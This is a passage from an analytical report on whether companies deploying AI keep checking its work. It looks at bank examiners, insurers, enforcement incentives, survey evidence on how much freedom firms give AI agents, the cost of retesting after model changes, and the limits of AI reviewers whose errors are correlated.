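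The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois bind the large developers that build the most powerful models, not companies that merely use them. An insurer that uses one of those models therefore has no duty under these laws to check what the model does with claims.

### Bank examiners

In 2011, US federal regulators published guidance on model risk, which told banks how to validate and monitor the models they use, such as those that score borrowers. They replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

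Banks therefore have no federal model-risk guidance for chatbots that talk to borrowers, and the guidance for older models that score borrowers is optional. The regulators said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

By June 2026, bank examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published the questions, documents and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use to examine AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), probably including most of the small banks that the federal guidance was not mainly written for. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount,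 Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six unnamed sources, that regulators were doing more to contain AI risks.

The OCC has also written a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers human control, testing, performance monitoring, suppliers and independent challenge, in which people who didn't build or choose a system look for its flaws (OCC, 2026). These topics closely match a deployer's safety overhead.

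It's too early to know whether examiners' questions have changed what banks do. The questions can lead banks to run tests if examiners ask for last quarter's results, since a bank that ran no tests has nothing to show. But if examiners accept a policy document, a bank can satisfy them with rules it doesn't follow.

### Insurers

Insurers could in principle do the same job as examiners, and they have a stronger incentive to do it well because they pay when a check fails. Catalini and colleagues argue that once law or contract makes failures expensive, vendors will compete to sell guaranteed results instead of AI agents. They expect the winners to be companies with enough money to cover failures and enough data to check cheaply, and they warn that this could leave reliable checking in the hands of a few large firms.

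For now, much ordinary business insurance seems to exclude AI or barely address it. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found significant gaps in the cover standard policies provide. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. By contrast, the reinsurer Munich Re has since 2018 sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. It examines a system before covering it.

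The Gallagher Re report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a very low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021. Many of these cases are copyright or other claims against developers, so they are a poor guide to what a deployer can expect to pay.

The effect of insurance on checking depends on its terms. In the earlier example, the claims insurer bears $100 of the harm from an error, and a review saves it $2.40. If its own liability policy pays $80 of the $100 and the premium doesn't depend on its checks, the insurer bears only $20, the same as the cost of a repair, so the review saves it nothing. If the policy excludes such errors, the firm bears the full $100 and keeps its reason to check. A policy that covers them can also preserve that reason by requiring tests or charging less to firms with fewer errors.

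Insurance alone cannot close the liability gap, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the law makes a firm responsible for $100 of a $1,000 loss, its insurer has no reason to demand checks that would prevent the other $900. Catalini and colleagues therefore want both strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault) and compulsory insurance.

### When outside pressure makes firms check

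Fines deter firms only if firms expect to pay them. Skipping the review in the original example saves the insurer $2.60 a claim, or $260,000 a year. To make skipping unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $5.2 million if a regulator inspects one firm in 20 each year, or $520,000 if it inspects half. New York City's fines could in theory add up to about $520,000 in a year, but there were only two complaints in two years, so an employer could reasonably expect to pay nothing. Colorado's 60-day period has a similar effect until 2030, because a firm can often wait for the attorney general's letter and then comply without paying a fine.

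The evidence is therefore strongest for enforcement, and the GDPR's lasting effect on advertising suppliers is consistent with this. But regulators can enforce the wrong thing. If a rule requires a log of reviews, firms will produce logs whether or not anyone reads the drafts. An inspector would learn more by planting drafts with known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them, which firms can also do themselves.

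Outside verification also seems to work, as long as the verifier doesn't depend on the firm. The evidence from the exempt American companies and the Gujarat auditors suggests that people who check themselves, or pay their own checker, miss problems or keep quiet about them. AI deployers usually choose and pay their auditors too. A regulator could cheaply copy the Gujarat experiment by repeating a small random share of the audits that firms submit.

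Demanding customers are the third source of pressure, and the main evidence here is the Chinese ISO survey. Customers can press a firm without a law behind them, but they need bargaining power and some idea of what to ask. A company with 2,000 insured delivery vans can ask its insurer how often the claims model wrongly refuses a claim, and switch insurers if it doesn't get an answer. A driver with one car usually can't do this, and that driver's losses are the most likely to fall in the liability gap.

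## How far the lessons of earlier technologies apply to AI

If firms adopt AI slowly, they have time to find faults before many people are harmed, so fines, auditors and demanding customers matter less. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and some researchers expect AI to spread at a similar pace wherever mistakes are dangerous. But AI is easier to start using than an electric motor, changes more often and produces more than people can read. Unlike any earlier technology, it can also check other systems of its own kind.

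### Slow adoption as a protection

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety already puts "speed limits" on AI in high-stakes work. They had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as judging criminal or insurance risk. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The two think a major reason is that complex models are hard to test for every situation they will meet. Regulators enforce some of this caution. Where they don't, Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to encourage much of it, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

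One of their main examples is Epic's sepsis model. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. But the example also counts against their argument, since the model was sending doctors false alerts before outsiders showed how poorly it performed. They also cite the EU's AI Act, but most of its high-risk rules have not yet taken effect.

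Narayanan and Kapoor's case for market discipline is strongest in self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and became the leader in safety, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. But four companies are a small sample, and car crashes are public, while wrongly refused insurance claims usually aren't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms often race to cut safety when other people suffer the harm, as American steamboat and mining companies did until regulation stopped them.

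The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to progress much faster. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis model has to hold meetings, pay a vendor and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without any of that. The forecasters cite one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

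Such figures include anyone who has used the tool, however rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures group replies that time is a poor measure of importance, because a single session can settle a major decision. That reply is fairly convincing for oversight, since an untested chatbot can contribute to a wrong diagnosis in two minutes.

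Both sides may be right about different kinds of adoption. A hospital can spend a year evaluating a sepsis model while its doctors consult a chatbot that nobody there has tested. Even oliviahelens, who thinks the essay understates AI's impact, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that organisations adopt AI slowly in safety-critical work.

Slow adoption also offers no protection against people outside the firm. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using it. Slow adoption might therefore protect an insurer's customers from its claims model, but it won't stop a fraudster from forging repair invoices with AI. It could make the fraud worse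 by delaying the insurer's detection software.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They also say that slowing change can give people time to shape the technology's effects.

### How much freedom firms gave agents in 2025

The most detailed evidence on AI agents in real use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or on trial with real users. Of these agents, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. Some 74% of teams relied on people to evaluate the agent's work.

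The percentages come from fewer answers than the headline numbers suggest. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps and only 31 the one about evaluation, so the 74% for human evaluation could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues write that teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, so the figure shows only how many used people at all. About half used an AI judge, usually together with people.

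Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed limited their agents by fixing the sequence of tasks in advance. Some let agents read a system but not change it, or tested the agents' changes in an isolated copy first. Several released agents to their own employees before customers, because staff could spot errors with less harm done.

Firms seem to have set most of these limits because their agents weren't reliable enough to be useful otherwise, and safety rules seem to have had little to do with it. When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners named technical performance (which includes reliability), 17% named compliance and 3% named governance. If unreliability was the main reason for the limits, the protection they provide will weaken as models improve.

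A more reliable agent should have more freedom, but a firm needs its own evidence of that reliability. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. These teams were probably better than average, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and AI events and studied only systems that had reached users.

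A July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found similar restraint (Fortune, 2025). Of those surveyed, 43% trusted AI agents with only limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. Workato and Amazon Web Services, which sell tools for building agents, sponsored the survey.

Agents had also spread less widely than the totals imply. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 88% of organisations used AI but that in almost every business function, fewer than 10% used agents. This is compatible with EY's finding that most large companies were piloting or deploying agents, since a company counts if it has one pilot in one department.

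### Did firms become more cautious in 2026?

VentureBeat's monthly surveys, reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), appear to show a sharp change among firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents at these firms said they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, or were working towards this within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

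The two samples are hard to compare. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members. The August group had 140 people, about 118 of them at firms with autonomous agents, and sampling error alone could move the August figure by about nine points either way. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Few products nearly double their users that quickly, so the August respondents probably worked at a different kind of firm.

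The larger share of final purchasing decision-makers in the August sample does not explain the fall. They made up 53% of respondents, up from 44% in July, but in July they were more willing than others to drop human review, with 88% allowing or planning it. With August's mix of respondents, July's overall figure would have been about 77%, so the change in mix should have raised the share slightly. Among decision-makers, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

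July's figure may also have been unusually high. In the June wave, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, two-thirds of firms allowed such changes or were building towards them. The fall to August is about 11 points from June, compared with 19 from July, and the smaller fall could be mostly chance.

The 56% also includes both current practice and plans. In August, 32% of respondents at firms with agents already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk agents or tasks, and another 24% were working towards it. A firm can easily abandon a plan within a month, so a fall in the total wouldn't mean that many firms had restored a human check they had removed.

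Firms have good reason to be wary of automated tests. Among those that tested before launch, 61% said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers. That figure counts firms with at least one such failure, so it doesn't measure how often tests miss faults. In June, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, though far more were prepared to rely on it. Relying on a test without fully trusting it can be reasonable, because under the break-even rule an imperfect test is good enough for a change that can do little damage.

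### No building project to hang checks on

Rebuilding a factory around electric motors took capital, engineers and somebody's approval, and each requirement gave the firm a chance to ask what could go wrong. A team that uses a free chatbot or buys a subscription may never have to ask for a budget. Fourteen of the 20 teams in the study by Pan and colleagues used a ready-made model without training it further, so even firms that build their own agents can skip much of the work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

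The AI Futures group thinks AI spreads easily because people can fit it into existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. But while a law firm knows which paralegals it employs and who supervises them, it may not know which chatbots its lawyers use, which would make their use harder to oversee.

Low start-up costs could also help, since a firm that adds a chatbot to its existing work has little changeover to pay for and should face less pressure from transition costs than the older record suggests. But the firm won't spend the savings on checks unless somebody decides that checks are needed, and there may be nobody responsible for that decision. On balance, easy adoption probably makes firms more likely to skip checks for small, informal uses. Large projects such as the insurer's claims system still need clean data, new screens and trained staff, so the older lessons about budgets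 and deadlines apply well to them.

### Testing again after every model change

An electric motor that passed its tests in 1920 would behave much the same in 1921, but a language model may be replaced within months, and its replacement can be worse at a particular firm's task even if it is better on average. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions, software and tests to one model's behaviour, so switching to a newer model can break a working agent. One team had to keep running old models alongside the new ones. Teams that had trained a model on their own data faced the extra cost of training its successor.

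Suppose an insurer keeps 500 closed claims as a test set, and a handler spends five minutes judging the model's draft for each one whenever the model changes. Each round takes about 42 hours, so four changes a year take 167 hours, or a tenth of a full-time post. That is 2% of the time needed to review every claim at an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, but 40% at one with 5,000.

Small firms are therefore likely to skip the later rounds of testing, even if they tested carefully the first time. They can postpone retesting by staying on a model they have already tested, as many organisations stayed on old versions of Apache, but developers eventually withdraw old models. A vendor can run some of the tests for its customers, though not on each customer's own cases.

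Retesting a model after each change takes much less work when a computer can check the answers. If an insurer's model only has to copy a policy number from a form, rerunning 500 cases takes a few minutes of computing and almost no staff time. Frequent model changes therefore make firms more likely to skip oversight mainly in work where people must judge the answers, such as deciding whether a claim is fair.

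### More output than people can read

Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that even agents that take minutes to complete a task are about ten times faster than people. Reviewers don't speed up in the same way, so a firm that reviews all of the agents' work soon has too few reviewers.

Respondents to a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, estimated that people verified 69% of AI agents' decisions. This is probably an overestimate. They expected a lower share in the long run, with a roughly even split between human and automated work in IT and customer support. If the share fell to 50% while the number of decisions doubled, people would check 45% more decisions than before, but the number left unchecked would more than triple.

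Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers now supervise machines. But they don't expect people to approve every action. In their Knight Columbia essay, they write that requiring approval for each one removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival.

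Firms prefer controls whose cost depends less on the volume of work. A firm can restrict what a system can access, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when errors pass a limit, and audit it occasionally. An insurer could let its model approve claims below $500 but not refuse any. Writing that rule costs about the same for 1,000 claims as for 100,000.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the same point more generally, that AI causes harm when someone deploys it, so deployers have many opportunities to limit what it does. Growing output will probably push firms to drop human review faster than the older record suggests. Firms that replace review with such limits may lose little safety, but a firm that drops review without setting them loses its main check.

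### Paying an AI to do the checking

AI reviewers could reverse much of this by making checks cheap. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested them on 30 pieces of AI-generated work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new conversation, together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by a different company's model raised the share to 56.7%.

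The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song matched reports to errors automatically, by location and keywords, so some correct findings may not have been counted. Newer models would probably find more errors. Still, the best pair missed about four errors in ten, which is poor if there is no other check.

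An AI reviewer that misses most errors can still be worth buying. In the earlier example, 4% of drafts contain an error, an uncaught error costs $300 and a repair costs $20. If an AI review costs 20 cents, it pays for itself by catching just 2% of the errors, ignoring false alarms, so few firms would have a reason to skip it.

The danger is that the AI reviewer replaces a better human one. The table assumes that the human reviewer costs $5 and catches 75% of errors, and that the AI reviewer catches 40%.

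| Who reviews each draft | Gain to the firm per task | Errors reaching customers per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $7.00 | 40 |
| A person | $10.40 | 10 |
| An AI | $11.28 | 24 |
| An AI, then a person | $11.32 | 6 |

Adding a human reviewer to the AI review gains the firm only four cents a task, and would lose it money if the errors the AI missed were slightly harder for people to find. A firm that cares only about its own costs might therefore dismiss its reviewers, which would let more than twice as many errors reach customers as human review alone. The AI review would lose its cost advantage if it wrongly flagged more than about one in six good drafts and a person had to check each flag.

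### Mistakes that reviewers share

The 40% in the table is a guess, and a firm may easily guess too high because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. If both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges also underrated more accurate models, so a firm that checks a new model with an old one could reject good work as well as pass bad work.

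Hiring more judges helps much less than it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of the questions. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges are worth nine. Kohli measured 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above about 2.6.

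All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were all wrong on 29 of them. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, instead of 90.9%, if the models' errors had been independent. Some of the supposed errors are probably reasonable disagreements, since the questions came from a collection known for dividing human readers. This doesn't help a firm much, because difficult insurance claims are often debatable too.

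Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring shared errors still changed the conclusion in up to 28% of comparisons between systems, making one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support it. A deployer who chose a vendor based on such a panel could pay more for a system that is no better.

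Cheaper AI judges have the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make decisions, which are faster and cost less. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one specialised model made with high confidence. Sending hard cases from the cheap judge to the expensive one therefore improved results only slightly.

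AI judges can also prefer AI writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI, but an AI judge rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The judge was reasonably good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, but much worse at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes. A firm using such a judge would be safer asking it whether a claim file contains a repair invoice than whether refusing the claim is fair.

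Shared errors can undo the savings in the table. Suppose the insurer replaces its human reviewers with an AI reviewer that it believes catches 40% of errors, but the true share is 10% because the AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the model it checks. The gain falls to $7.92 a task, below the $10.40 the insurer earned with human reviewers.

AI reviewers therefore make a firm less likely to skip checking entirely but more likely to skip human checking. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, every team that used an AI judge also had people check answers. In two cases, the judge scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the answers with low scores, and people checked a random sample of the rest. The sample matters most for errors that the judge shares with the model it checks, because the judge can give those answers high confidence scores.
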